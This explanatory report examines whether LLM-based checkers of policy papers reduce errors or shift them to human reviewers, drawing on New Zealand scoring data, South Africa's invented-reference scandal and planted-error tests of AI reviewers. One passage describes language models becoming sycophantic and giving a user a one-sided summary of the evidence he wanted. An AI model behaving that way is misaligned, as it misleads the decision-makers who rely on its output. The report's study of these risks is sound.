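# Automated checking of policy documents: whether it reduces errors or moves them into human review

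## How policy documents are checked and what an automated checker adds

A policy document sets out a problem that a government or other organisation faces, the evidence about it, the possible responses and, usually, a recommendation. Ministers, boards and officials act on these documents, often without time to verify them, so organisations have people check a draft before anyone relies on it. Some organisations are now trying out software that checks the draft before those people do. An *automated checker* compares a draft with a set of criteria and lists possible faults in its argument, clarity and evidence. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which has learned from very large amounts of text to produce written answers to written instructions. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's impact assessments, has run trials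 of such tools. It is still unclear whether the tools reduce errors in finished documents or mostly change who has to find them.

Errors in policy documents come in two kinds. A *wrong-content error* is visible in the text, as when a briefing puts the cost of a scheme at $40 million but the figure in the agency's own accounts is $400 million. A *missing-content error* is the omission of something the document should include, as when a briefing recommends a subsidy without mentioning that a regulation might do the same job. A reader can catch the wrong figure by checking it against the accounts, but to notice the missing alternative, the reader has to know or work out what a complete briefing would have contained.

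### From draft to decision

Suppose an analyst in a New Zealand ministry is writing a briefing on whether to subsidise home insulation. New Zealand is a good example because its government publishes the standards for such papers and has tested how consistently people apply them.

The analyst responsible for the draft, whether or not AI helped to write it, is the *writer* and checks it first. The Policy Project (2024), a unit of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), has offered a checklist for writers and the colleagues who review their work. A colleague reads the draft next, and can now use the Policy Project's *Peer-review worksheet for policy papers* (2026), a form that lists short statements about the paper, each with boxes for yes, no and not applicable, and space for comments. A manager then signs the paper out, which means accepting it as fit to go to the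 minister. The colleague and the manager are both *reviewers*, people who must judge the draft before anyone uses or publishes it.

Cabinet papers and regulatory impact assessments, which estimate what a proposed rule would cost and achieve, are typically also reviewed outside the agency, according to Scott (2023) in *Policy Quality Framework Independent Panel Review of Papers*. Other agencies, DPMC's own policy advisers or committees of officials comment on them. But a Cabinet paper belongs to the minister who presents it, and Scott notes that ministers sometimes add political material, narrow the range of options or cut back the discussion of risks, so an omission may be deliberate.

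Each agency also checks papers after delivering them, too late to improve those papers. Every year it draws a random sample, has a panel or an outside assessor score the papers, and publishes the average. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) suggests four three-hour meetings for 30 papers, which allows 24 minutes of discussion per paper, on top of the members' own reading.

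### What reviewers look for

All of these people can work from the same standards. The Policy Project's *Policy Quality Framework* (2025) lists sixteen elements of good advice under four headings. (The guide for panels still speaks of seventeen, but its own appendix lists sixteen.)

| Standard | Elements | What it would ask of the insulation briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 2 | Why is the minister getting this now, what must she do with it, and what did earlier papers decide? |
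| Analysis | 7 | How many homes are cold and why? What are the options, including doing nothing, and how do they compare? What do landlords, tenants and Māori think? How good is the evidence? |
| Advice | 4 | Which option does the agency prefer, what could go wrong, and does the paper say so frankly and readably? |
| Action | 3 | Who would run the scheme, what happens next, and how would anyone know whether it worked? |

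A panel usually has three to five members. Each reads the paper alone and ticks off the elements, and then they agree on one score from 1 to 5, with half marks allowed. The score reflects whether the manager should have signed the paper out. A 2 means that it should not have gone out, a 3 means that it was good enough to sign out but had several things to improve, and a 4 means that the manager could have signed it out with confidence. Panels may note that the writer was short of time but may not raise the score for it.

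Most of the elements cover whether something is present, such as whether the paper "identifies", "explains" or "sets out" a point. They help a reviewer notice missing content but focus less on incorrect content. Under the framework, evidence should be up to date and unbiased, yet no element explicitly requires the reviewer to open a cited source or recalculate a figure.

### How far experienced reviewers agree

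A 2021 evaluation found that agencies were not confident in these scores, so DPMC set up a panel of four experienced assessors to test them. It asked each agency for two papers from its 2021/22 sample, one picked at random from those with a score of 3 and one from those with a 4. Scott, who chaired the panel, reports that 26 agencies sent 52 papers, of which 25 counted as 3s and 27 as 4s after some rounding. The panel rescored all the papers without knowing their original scores.

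| First score | Papers | New panel's average | Same score | Within half a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 3.06 | 44% | 88% |
| 4 | 27 | 3.22 | 19% | 41% |

This is decent agreement for the 3s but poor agreement for the 4s, 59% of which lost a full mark or more. Scott's text puts the average drop at about half a mark, but the averages in the same report give nearly 0.8. Papers that had been a whole mark apart were now 0.16 apart, so the new panel could barely tell the "good" papers from the "acceptable" ones. Ten of the 52 fell below 3, the threshold for sign-out. The DPMC web page on the framework describes the overall result as a high level of consistency, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the 4s.

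Some of the gap has innocent explanations. The new panel saw only the papers, while agency panels often knew the background. Scott also suspects that some assessors mark down for faults while others reward strengths, and that people dislike giving a colleague's paper less than a 3. Any noisy scale would also produce part of the drop, because papers picked for their high scores will include some that scored high by chance. The panel was not wholly independent of the first scores either, since about half of them came from NZIER, the research institute Scott belongs to.

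The exercise measured agreement about overall quality. Nobody counted the errors in the 52 papers, so the results don't show what share of errors human reviewers find. The closest evidence is the panel's list of recurring omissions. Scott judged the papers largely fit for purpose, but very few compared a range of options systematically against clear criteria. Discussion of implementation was thin. Papers often listed the agencies consulted without reporting their views, and only a handful made a decent attempt at analysing the implications of the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. Agencies had already delivered these papers and judged most of them acceptable or better. So policy papers in New Zealand often still have missing content after ordinary human review, even allowing for the Cabinet papers from which a minister wanted the alternatives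 left out.

### Invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy

Reviewers can also miss wrong content, including errors that anyone could find with a search engine. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft National AI Policy for public comment. Cabinet had already approved it (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft were to works that do not exist.

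Outsiders found these errors after a civil rights group called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April, prompting the news outlet News24 to investigate. TechCentral's *ANC piles pressure on Malatsi over AI policy fiasco* reports that editors of three journals told News24 their journals had never published the articles credited to them. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. The six references are *escaped errors*, meaning errors still in a document when someone publishes or uses it.

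The public explanation of how the false references went unnoticed is incomplete. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* describes a parliamentary hearing on 26 May at which the department's director-general said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy without disclosing it. She traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but when the committee's chairperson asked whether the false references had come from it, she would not confirm that they had. Malatsi said that nobody had declared the use of AI and that the department's own processes had not identified a problem before News24's report.

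By September the minister was blunter. *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from his explanation. A few days earlier, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) had quoted him as saying that his side was "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. Both statements can be true, because people can argue hard about what a policy proposes and never look up a reference. Looking up all 67 references would take one person perhaps a few hours, so the time needed does not explain the failure to check them. It seems more likely that everyone involved assumed that checking them was someone else's job.

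Within a week a second department had the same problem. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials over invented references in a white paper on citizenship and immigration, which Cabinet had also approved. iAfrica's *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe* puts the number of invented references at more than 100. iAfrica's *Two South African Home Affairs Officials Suspended After AI Hallucinations Found* reports that the department's initial review suggested someone had added the reference list afterwards and that the body of the paper never cites it. If that is right, only a check of the final version could have found the errors, because the earlier text did not contain them.

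iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* lists other cases, including similar trouble with the consulting firm Deloitte's reports for governments in Australia and Canada in 2025. We know about all of these cases because outsiders looked for them. They show that such errors can pass several layers of approval, but we can't calculate an error rate from them, and New Zealand's procedures differ from South Africa's.

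### How an automated checker works

Products differ, but the basic design is simple. Here it is with the insulation briefing, at the point where the writer has finished a draft and no colleague has seen it:

1. Someone in the ministry writes the criteria. The statements in the peer-review worksheet would do as a start, for instance that the analysis clearly defines the problem.
2. The software joins the criteria and the text of the draft into one long instruction and passes it to the language model. It may cut a long document into parts, at the risk that two figures which contradict each other end up in different parts.
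3. The model produces a list of *flags*. Each flag reports one possible fault, ideally with the passage concerned and a reason: page 3 gives the cost per home as $4,200 and the annex gives $2,400; the paper compares the subsidy with no alternative.
4. The writer goes through the flags and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a flag about a figure may take a minute. Accepting one about a missing option may take a week of analysis.
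5. The reviewer receives the revised draft. Depending on the set-up, it comes alone, with a note that the check is complete, or with the full list of flags and the writer's replies.

The criteria and the material available to the model limit what step 3 can produce. If the ministry pasted in the sixteen elements unchanged, the model would have no instruction to confirm that a reference exists. The model also has only the draft and whatever it learned in training. The South African references named real journals and looked like any others on the page, so a checker without a connection to a library catalogue or search engine could judge only whether they looked plausible. Some of New Zealand's elements raise a similar difficulty. Under the framework, advice should reflect both what the minister requested and what she needs, but a model that has not been given her request cannot compare the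 two.

This kind of checking is separate from drafting with AI. In South Africa the officials used ChatGPT to edit the policy, so its output could go straight into the text. A checker produces a list of comments, and a person decides what to do with the document. The two overlap when a tool also suggests replacement wording, because a writer who pastes it in is drafting with AI and needs to check the new sentence like any other. An organisation can also use one without the other, by running a checker on a draft written entirely without AI or by drafting with AI and having no checker.

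### Counting what a check finds

Automated checkers and human reviewers can both be judged by their hit rate and their false alarms. The *hit rate* is the share of the real errors in a document that they find. If the insulation briefing contains ten errors and the software flags five of them, its hit rate is 50%. A *false alarm* is a flag on something that is not an error. For example, the software might flag the briefing for failing to discuss regulation when the minister had ruled it out months ago in an earlier paper. The guide for panels recommends telling assessors about limits of this kind, and a checker would need the same information.

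Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. A checker that flags every sentence has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because the writer must reread everything to find the real faults.

Neither measure gives the number of errors that escape, because that also depends on what the writer and reviewer do next. In the earlier example of ten errors, a reviewer who finds half of them without any software would let five escape. With the checker, five errors are flagged, the writer fixes four and wrongly dismisses one, and six reach the reviewer. If she still finds half, three escape, but if she reads less closely because the software has already checked the draft, and finds only one, five escape, the same number as without the checker.

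Two terms describe what might have happened to her. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a tool's advice, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. For example, she does not add up the cost table because the software flagged nothing in it. *False reassurance* is increased confidence in a document because a tool passed it, although errors remain. Her manager, for example, approves the briefing more readily after seeing that the check is complete.

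Measuring any of this requires knowing how many errors a document originally contained, which is unknown for real drafts. Researchers therefore run *planted-error tests*, in which they put known errors into documents and count how many a checker or reviewer finds. False figures are easy to plant, but omissions are harder. Deleting an option from a paper leaves a single known gap only if the paper was complete beforehand, and Scott's panel saw few complete papers.

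## Three views of what automated checking does to errors

Government bodies had few counts of this kind when they began trying AI tools, so people have argued about automated checkers mostly from experience and common sense. They make three claims, all of which could be true of the same tool. The first is that a checker removes errors early, when they are easy to fix, and holds every draft to the same criteria. The second is that it moves work and errors to later stages, because somebody has to judge its flags and find whatever it missed. The third is that writers and reviewers become less careful once a draft passes the check.

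### Finding errors while they are cheap to fix

The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which had been experimenting with AI for some months, described what it called a more ambitious idea in a December blog post. Analysts anywhere in the British government would be able to get AI feedback on an impact assessment before formally submitting it to the Committee. The aim was to catch basic analytical errors early, when they are easier to fix.

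In the formal process, an error found late can mean another round of review. The government guidance *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny* covers the early document in which a department compares possible responses to a problem. If the Committee has serious concerns, it issues an initial review notice. The policy team addresses the concerns and resubmits the document, and the Committee reviews it again before rating it green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose). A team that has left out the effects on small businesses, for example, would rather learn this from software on the day it finishes the draft than from the Committee.

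Errors also spread further the longer they go uncorrected. On the first afternoon, the writer of the insulation briefing can fix its two conflicting costs per home by correcting one number. A month later, the ministry may have multiplied the wrong figure by the number of homes, compared the total with other options and consulted the Treasury on the result. A missing option is worse, because the ministry may have to repeat the consultation.

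New Zealand's figures support the argument for applying the same criteria to every draft, since Scott's rescoring suggested that the verdict on a paper depends partly on who reads it. Software can apply the same written instructions to the fiftieth paper of the week as to the first. It could help without being as good as an experienced reviewer, because a department could run it on every draft, including the minor ones that no senior person has time to read closely.

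Others see similar possibilities. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, suggests that officials could ask a language model for feedback on their ideas and spend the time they save finding out how hospitals or other services really work. In response to worries about checking a model's output, it argues that officials make mistakes and have biases too, so checking a model's work is much like checking a colleague's. In Australia, some of the senior public servants interviewed for *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) found the tools particularly useful for spotting inconsistencies between policies and legislation. New Zealand officials were exploring AI for regulatory assessments by June 2025, according to a briefing in the Ministry for Regulation's *OIA Response Use of AI in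 government* (2026).

### What the Committee learned from its own trials

The feedback service for departments was only an idea, but the Regulatory Policy Committee had tried AI in its own office, with mixed results. Automatic transcripts were accurate enough to use as minutes after light editing. AI could search hundreds of past opinions faster and more thoroughly than a person, and it wrote acceptable first drafts of routine documents. But it could not identify the critical analytical weaknesses in an impact assessment. It could check whether an assessment followed the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on comparing options, but it could not tell whether the assumptions behind the costs and benefits were defensible in the circumstances.

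The main difficulty was deciding how critical the software should be. The Committee had built a "master prompt", a standing instruction that makes the model draft opinions in the Committee's style. The model raised unhelpful objections to everything if the prompt was too critical and missed genuine gaps if it was too lenient. The useful range between the two was narrow, and it shifted with the quality of the underlying analysis.

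This is a trade-off between hit rate and false alarms, but the moving range makes it harder to manage. If different assessments need different degrees of severity, any single setting will be wrong for some of them. Adjusting the setting for each draft would require knowing how good the draft was, which is what the check was meant to establish. So applying the same criteria to every draft is less of an advantage than it appears. The Committee's experience comes from drafting opinions, though, and more false alarms might be acceptable in a tool that only lists possible faults for the writer.

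The Committee was considering using its archive of past opinions as training data, but did not know whether this would improve the analysis or only teach the system to imitate the house style more convincingly. Most public bodies have no such archive. Jeni Tennison, who chairs an advisory panel on responsible AI for Britain's Government Digital Service, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that the output of language models is hard to evaluate when an organisation has no collection of questions answered well. She was writing about tools that answer questions, but a checker needs examples too. The Committee's archive records the gaps that the Committee objected to, but not those it overlooked.

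The Committee also raised three doubts about the feedback service itself, and said that it did not know the answers:

- Departments might not use it, or might treat it as another box-ticking exercise.
- Feedback might teach people to game the system without improving their analysis.
- Early informal feedback might create expectations about what the Committee would eventually say, and so undermine formal scrutiny.

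An analyst can game the software by responding to a flag about missing alternatives with a sentence stating that officials considered regulation and rejected it. The flag disappears although nobody has done the analysis. The paper is now worse in one respect, because the added sentence can hide the gap from a reviewer who would have noticed it. The worry about expectations is more political, since a department whose draft raised no flags will object if it then receives a red rating.

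It is unclear whether the Regulatory Policy Committee took the idea further. In June 2026 the December post was still the only entry on its *Artificial intelligence* page. In March, Figueiredo (2026) had reported in *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* that officials were considering scrapping the Committee. In April, the RSS, Britain's Royal Statistical Society, and the charity Sense About Science wrote to the prime minister, concerned about reported plans to replace the Committee's work with an internal spot-check of impact assessments. The Committee was still at work in late November, when its chair complained about overdue reviews of existing regulations (Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*). The Committee's future matters here because the proposal assumed that experts would scrutinise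 the assessments after the software had checked them. If only a spot-check followed, there would be no second chance to find many of the errors the software missed.

### Passing the work along

The view that automated checkers move work around without removing much of it has no obvious advocate in government, but parts of it appear in several places.

The Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office developed a tool to search British law for duties to report or consult, as part of an effort to find disproportionate ones. Lord Hermer, the Attorney General, told Parliament that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful or unnecessary (Hermer (2026), in *Government Departments*). Officials therefore still have to judge the duties it finds. The tool searches statutes rather than draft policies, but a policy checker divides the work between software and people in the same way.

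Suppose the checker produces 30 flags on the insulation briefing and five of them point to real errors. The writer has to look into all 30. A false alarm can take longer than a real error, because to show that the briefing was right to leave out regulation, she has to find the earlier paper in which the minister ruled it out. If the writer is short of time, she may add a paragraph on regulation to be safe. The tool has then in effect added a fault, because the minister gets a longer briefing about an option she has already rejected.

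The work also tends to fall on subject experts. The Institute for Government points out that language models often give wrong answers that sound plausible, and that spotting them takes knowledge of the subject. This applies to flags as well as drafts. A junior analyst may not be able to tell whether a flag is right, so she asks a colleague who can, usually the busiest person in the team.

This may get worse. Officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which language models do quickly. The Institute therefore expects AI to make expertise more important and harder to acquire. It suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff, or having senior officials train them in a way closer to how law firms train recruits.

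The errors that reach the reviewer would be the difficult ones. If the Committee's experience is a guide, software can deal with departures from the Green Book and leave the indefensible assumptions in place. Supporters of early checking would call that a success because the reviewer can now concentrate on the assumptions, but she can do so only if the organisation leaves her the time. *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the UK's Government Communications, describes a fictional manager, Robert, who cuts his team because he assumes that AI assistants will do much of its work. The remaining staff have to manage the AI as well as everything it cannot do. They are afraid to object, and the service gets worse. A department that bought a checker to save money could easily make the same mistake with its reviewers.

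### A passed check as a reason to relax

Robert is one of several invented characters in the toolkit, which also contains the fullest official account of why people stop checking. Holly Marquez and Moira Nicolson wrote the toolkit after helping to introduce Assist, a general-purpose AI tool that staff in more than 200 government organisations have used. They were interested in risks that arise when well-meaning people make ordinary decisions. They had few past incidents to learn from, so they began with thought experiments. These show how an error could get through but not how often one does.

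Nithya, an analyst, has to write an urgent briefing on a policy she knows little about. She asks an AI tool to do the research and is impressed by how accurate the answer sounds. She looks quickly for obvious errors and pastes it into the briefing, with no time to compare it with official sources. Colleagues are already citing the briefing when somebody discovers that the information is wrong.

Jordan, a researcher who already has a view, asks the tool to summarise findings that demonstrate a positive impact. It gives him those findings and plays down the rest. Government Communications attributes this partly to how developers train language models. People rate the answers, and models can become "sycophantic", producing what the user seems to want to hear. Jordan is satisfied because the summary matches his opinion. Decision-makers act on the summary and have to revise their decisions months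 later.

Nithya and Jordan both use AI to produce text, so their cases apply to checkers only with some adjustment. A rushed analyst might run a checker ten minutes before the deadline, see three minor flags and send the paper. A researcher with Jordan's habits might ask whether the evidence supports the subsidy when he should ask what evidence there is against it. A writer who controls the instructions can therefore get an easier check without meaning to, which connects the worry about carelessness to the Committee's problem with its lenient setting.

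Sarah's case is the closest to reviewing, although it concerns recruitment. Her organisation provides a tool that scores job applications and gives a short reason for each score. As a manager, she is supposed to check the scores before choosing whom to interview. She reads them, finds the scores and reasons plausible, and changes nothing. She assumes her organisation wouldn't encourage her to use the tool if it weren't reliable. She also doesn't ask anyone else to assess the applications.

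Sarah has done what the rules required, or at least she would appear to have done so in the records. Much of the failure happened before she opened the tool, when her organisation decided to buy it for this purpose and made the training optional. The same could happen with a note saying that a briefing's automated check is complete. The reviewer would read the note as her department's opinion of the paper, when it might mean only that a program had finished running.

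The usual reply is that a human remains "in the loop", overseeing the software and able to overrule it. Government Communications considers this inadequate by itself. People can be poor at judging an algorithm's output and deciding when to override it. To do it well, they need enough time, knowledge of the subject and the tool, and the authority to challenge what it produces. Nithya lacks the time and the knowledge. A junior official reviewing a paper that her director wants out by five o'clock may lack the authority. People who use a tool to save time also have little wish to spend that time checking it. Terms and conditions that make users promise to check don't solve this, because many people never read them.

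The toolkit also cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, in which 90% of the judges' overrides increased bias. This evidence comes from courtrooms and concerns a different failure, in which people intervene but mostly make things worse. A reviewer could do the same by dismissing correct flags, so getting people to resist the tool is not enough.

Quality assurance is the first of the toolkit's six categories of risk. Organisations should ask whether staff know enough to judge the output, whether deadlines will leave them time to do so, and whether managers will shrink the team because they assume the tool is good. People who find checking dull may skip it or stop using the tool. Recommended remedies include comparing the tool with humans on specific tasks, telling teams which tasks need the most checking, and monitoring the quality of work. The Assist team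 made its own training mandatory and met every fortnight to discuss the risks it had identified.

A list of flags might instead make a reviewer more careful by directing her to weak passages that she would have skimmed. She would also learn not to rely on a checker that is often wrong, but nobody would keep such a checker for long. The danger is greater with a good checker, because a reviewer who has seen it be right twenty times has a sensible reason to look less closely the next time. Experiments on automation bias have tested whether people do this.

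### What policy staff report

Interviews and surveys of people who do policy work contain support for all three views, but they cover generative AI in general, not checkers. Hart and colleagues spoke to 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. They looked for people who knew about AI in policy work, partly through professional networks, so their sample probably knew more about it than officials in general. The models have also improved a good deal since then.

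Most interviewees expected AI to support public servants, not replace them, and many hoped it would take over dull, repetitive tasks. One worried that removing those tasks would leave only demanding work. Interviewees were also concerned about wrong answers going undetected, and one warned against treating a chatbot as a "buddy". Another, Participant 2, was enthusiastic, asking why anyone would improve the candle when they could use a light bulb, but also warned of "learned helplessness" among staff who lack the skills to analyse the tools' output. I don't think these views conflict, because someone can want the tool and still distrust its effect on colleagues.

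Interviewees widely agreed that AI in policy work needs adequate human oversight, but Sarah's case makes that agreement less reassuring. One interviewee described the problem when discussing Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money that many welfare recipients did not owe. The interviewee said that officials already had obligations but people did not take them seriously, and that questioning an AI system's output takes real effort from each individual.

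Hart and colleagues asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to identify any errors in their report, and state near the front that it found none. But the next page contains the phrase "in accordance a methodology", and a few pages later comes "GenAI adoption of mitigates the risks". These errors are harmless, and somebody may have introduced them after the check. A human reviewer had also read the report. Still, a reader who believed the statement about Copilot would have had less reason to look for such obvious errors.

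British evidence is thinner. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, published in May 2026, draws on eight interviews and a survey to which 554 analysts at 94 UK think tanks were invited. It found that AI played a fairly minor part in their analysis and mostly helped with menial tasks and publication. The analysts' biggest concern was that inappropriate use would lower the quality of the analysis. *GenAI on the rise*, a Global Government Forum report on a survey of UK public servants from about mid-2025, found that more than two-thirds thought generative AI could improve policy development and analysis, while 41.9% had come across errors at work that the tools had caused. The 41.9% includes only people who noticed an error, so it misses unnoticed errors, which are the more important ones if the worry about carelessness is right.

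### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, on which the views lead to different expectations.

| Question | If checking removes errors early | If checking moves the work | If a pass makes people careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the checker catch? | Enough basic errors to spare the reviewer | Easy errors, with many false alarms | Perhaps a lot, which is why people trust it |
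| Do reviewers ease off? | No, they turn to harder problems | No, they have more to sort out | Yes, especially where there are no flags |
| What do writers do with flags? | Correct the faults | Spend time sorting them or pass them on | Make the flags go away and stop checking |
| What is the net result? | Fewer escaped errors for less work | Similar errors, with the work elsewhere | As many escaped errors or more, and greater confidence |

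How much easing off would cancel the benefit depends on what the checker catches. Let *r* be the reviewer's hit rate without the software, and *c* the share of all errors that the writer corrects because of it. The same number of errors escape as before if the reviewer's hit rate on what remains falls to (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). Take a reviewer who normally finds half the errors. If the checker leads the writer to fix 40% of them, the reviewer's hit rate has to fall from 50% to about 17% before the benefit disappears. If the writer fixes only 10%, a fall to 44% is enough. So a weak checker does harm if people relax even slightly, while a strong one leaves more room for it. (This counts all errors as equal, though one missing option may matter more than ten wrong footnotes.)

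However, a low hit rate doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. The earlier briefing had ten errors, of which she would find five unaided. If the writer uses the checker to fix four of those five, six errors reach her. Reading as carefully as ever, she finds the one remaining error that she would have found unaided and misses the other five. Her hit rate is now 17%, the same as if she had relaxed. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know which errors she finds with and without the software, as well as how many.

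## Which errors automated checkers find and which they miss

The best measurements of what automated checkers catch come from tests on scientific papers, because journals and conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can read closely and have begun to use AI reviewers. Like a policy paper, a scientific paper sets out a problem, presents evidence and argues for a conclusion. But it usually has more mathematics and more references, and its author doesn't have to work within limits set by a minister. The patterns below are therefore more likely to apply to policy work than the exact numbers.

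### Planting errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. He gave the altered papers to several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and to two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. A language model then compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors to decide which it had found.

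The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported everything they measured. Without it, a reader can't rule out that they measured many things and published only the flattering results.

These hit rates depend on how hard Litvak made the test. The models easily found the basic errors in his first version, so he made them subtler over several rounds. In an ordinary psychology paper, GPT-5.5 might therefore find more than 71% of the errors, if most real errors are basic, or fewer, if many are of a kind that nobody thought to plant. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas in which the best set-up found 71.6%, but the close match may be a coincidence, since nobody calibrated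 the two sets of errors against each other.

Planted-error tests are useful for comparing two checkers on the same errors, but they don't reliably predict how many errors a checker will miss in a real document. Litvak would like to weight each type of error by how often it occurs in real papers, but those frequencies are unknown, and finding them would take a lot of expert reading. He also admits that he only spot-checked the 100 errors he planted and did not verify them all by hand.

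The study did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper and seven for every planted error it found. Many of the other comments may be correct, because the original papers already had faults, but someone would still have to read them all.

### Hit rates by type of error

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They made three altered copies of each paper, each with up to four planted errors, and kept one copy unaltered. The 357 errors ranged from subtle to blatant.

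The researchers had built one of the twelve systems, Skepthical. It had the highest hit rate in astrophysics (71%) and the second highest in machine learning (77%), behind GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions (81%). They finalized Skepthical's design before collecting the papers, and they report that GPT-5.5 with shorter instructions came within two percentage points of Skepthical in astrophysics. Still, their ranking deserves less weight than the patterns that hold for systems they did not build. The table gives the range for the three strongest systems: Skepthical, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, and Claude Code with the same instructions. Claude Code is an AI agent that can run programs and fetch files.

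| Type of error | Example | Hit rate, astrophysics | Hit rate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | The summary mentions 140 galaxies and the paper studies 14 | 80–91% | 87–91% |
| Mathematics | A formula multiplies terms that it should add | 71–76% | 71–91% |
| General | The summary contradicts the results | 56–82% | 76–84% |
| Citations | The paper reverses the conclusion of a study it cites | 18–47% | 53–60% |

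Automated checkers are good at finding figures that contradict each other, such as the two costs per home in the insulation briefing, but much worse at finding claims that their cited sources do not support.

The share of errors found also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error raised Claude's share to 53% and Gemini's to 21%. Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field. A department could therefore use an AI checker and still miss almost all of its errors.

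The systems generally found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones, but among the general errors, those of middling severity were the hardest to find. The systems found typos more often than mismatches between methods and results, or "phantom evidence", meaning a reference to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. In one case, Zubeldia and colleagues had added a remark that "preliminary checks" supported a choice, although the paper reports no such checks. The policy equivalent is an analyst's unsupported claim that officials considered regulation and rejected it. On average, the more capable systems found 41% of the errors of middling severity in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning.

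#### Checking sources

All the references in this test were real. The planted errors changed only the paper's claims about them, so the results don't show how well a checker would detect invented references like those in South Africa's draft AI policy. Checking whether a reference exists should be easier than checking whether it supports a claim, if the software can search a catalogue.

Skepthical downloads the cited papers and compares them with the claims. This gave it a hit rate of 47% for citation errors in astrophysics, where no other system exceeded 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the other models' training data already included much of the literature. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers, but Zubeldia and colleagues examined the logs of its astrophysics runs and found that it never did. Designers therefore have to make the search a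 compulsory step, since a checker with access to a search tool won't necessarily use it.

Even then, the search covers only the claims the software selects. Skepthical picks roughly one cited claim for every 10,000 characters of text, up to ten, plus up to three more that look suspicious. Most of the citation errors its citation check missed were in claims it had not selected. A manager who reads "citations checked" on a briefing would probably assume the software had checked them all.

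#### The test behind the AAAI pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest live trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a major conference on artificial intelligence. The team produced an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in under a day and for less than a dollar per paper. The reviews were labelled as AI, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer.

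The team also tested its system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. A language model given a single instruction found 43% of them. The full system found 64%, by making five passes over each paper with a different focus each time, then criticising and revising its draft review. It did best on errors in technical correctness, finding 76%, and worst on errors about the significance of the work, finding 45%. The pass devoted to significance had found 53% of those errors, but the system dropped some of them when it assembled the final review. A policy checker that shortens its list of flags for busy readers could lose real errors in the same way.

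### False alarms

Planted errors have known answers, but a flag on an unaltered paper may point to a real mistake. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore judged the flags that each system raised on the unaltered copies. A language model first picked out the definite criticisms, leaving out tentative ones. Panels of language models then judged general criticisms against the paper and citation criticisms against the cited sources. A program recalculated the numbers, and Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the criticisms of mathematics. The false-alarm rate is the share of flags judged clearly false, so doubtful cases do not count as false alarms.

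| System | Astrophysics, one-sentence request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, one-sentence request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | – | 2.8% | – | 4.0% |

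The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool, was tested only on astrophysics and also had a rate below 9%. The two small specialised models had the highest rates.

Flags on mathematics were the least reliable. The judges considered 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general flags. Mathematics flags made up half of all false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that authors leave out steps and assumptions that specialists can fill in, so a model that fills them in differently can flag a correct equation.

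The judge may also have been wrong. Skepthical's mathematics module judged all the mathematical flags, including Skepthical's own, some of which had already passed through the same module. This could make Skepthical's false-alarm rate look better than it is. Nobody checked the false-alarm verdicts by hand. One of the researchers checked the verdicts on hits for a single paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but the judging models' verdicts agreed much less on general false alarms than on hits.

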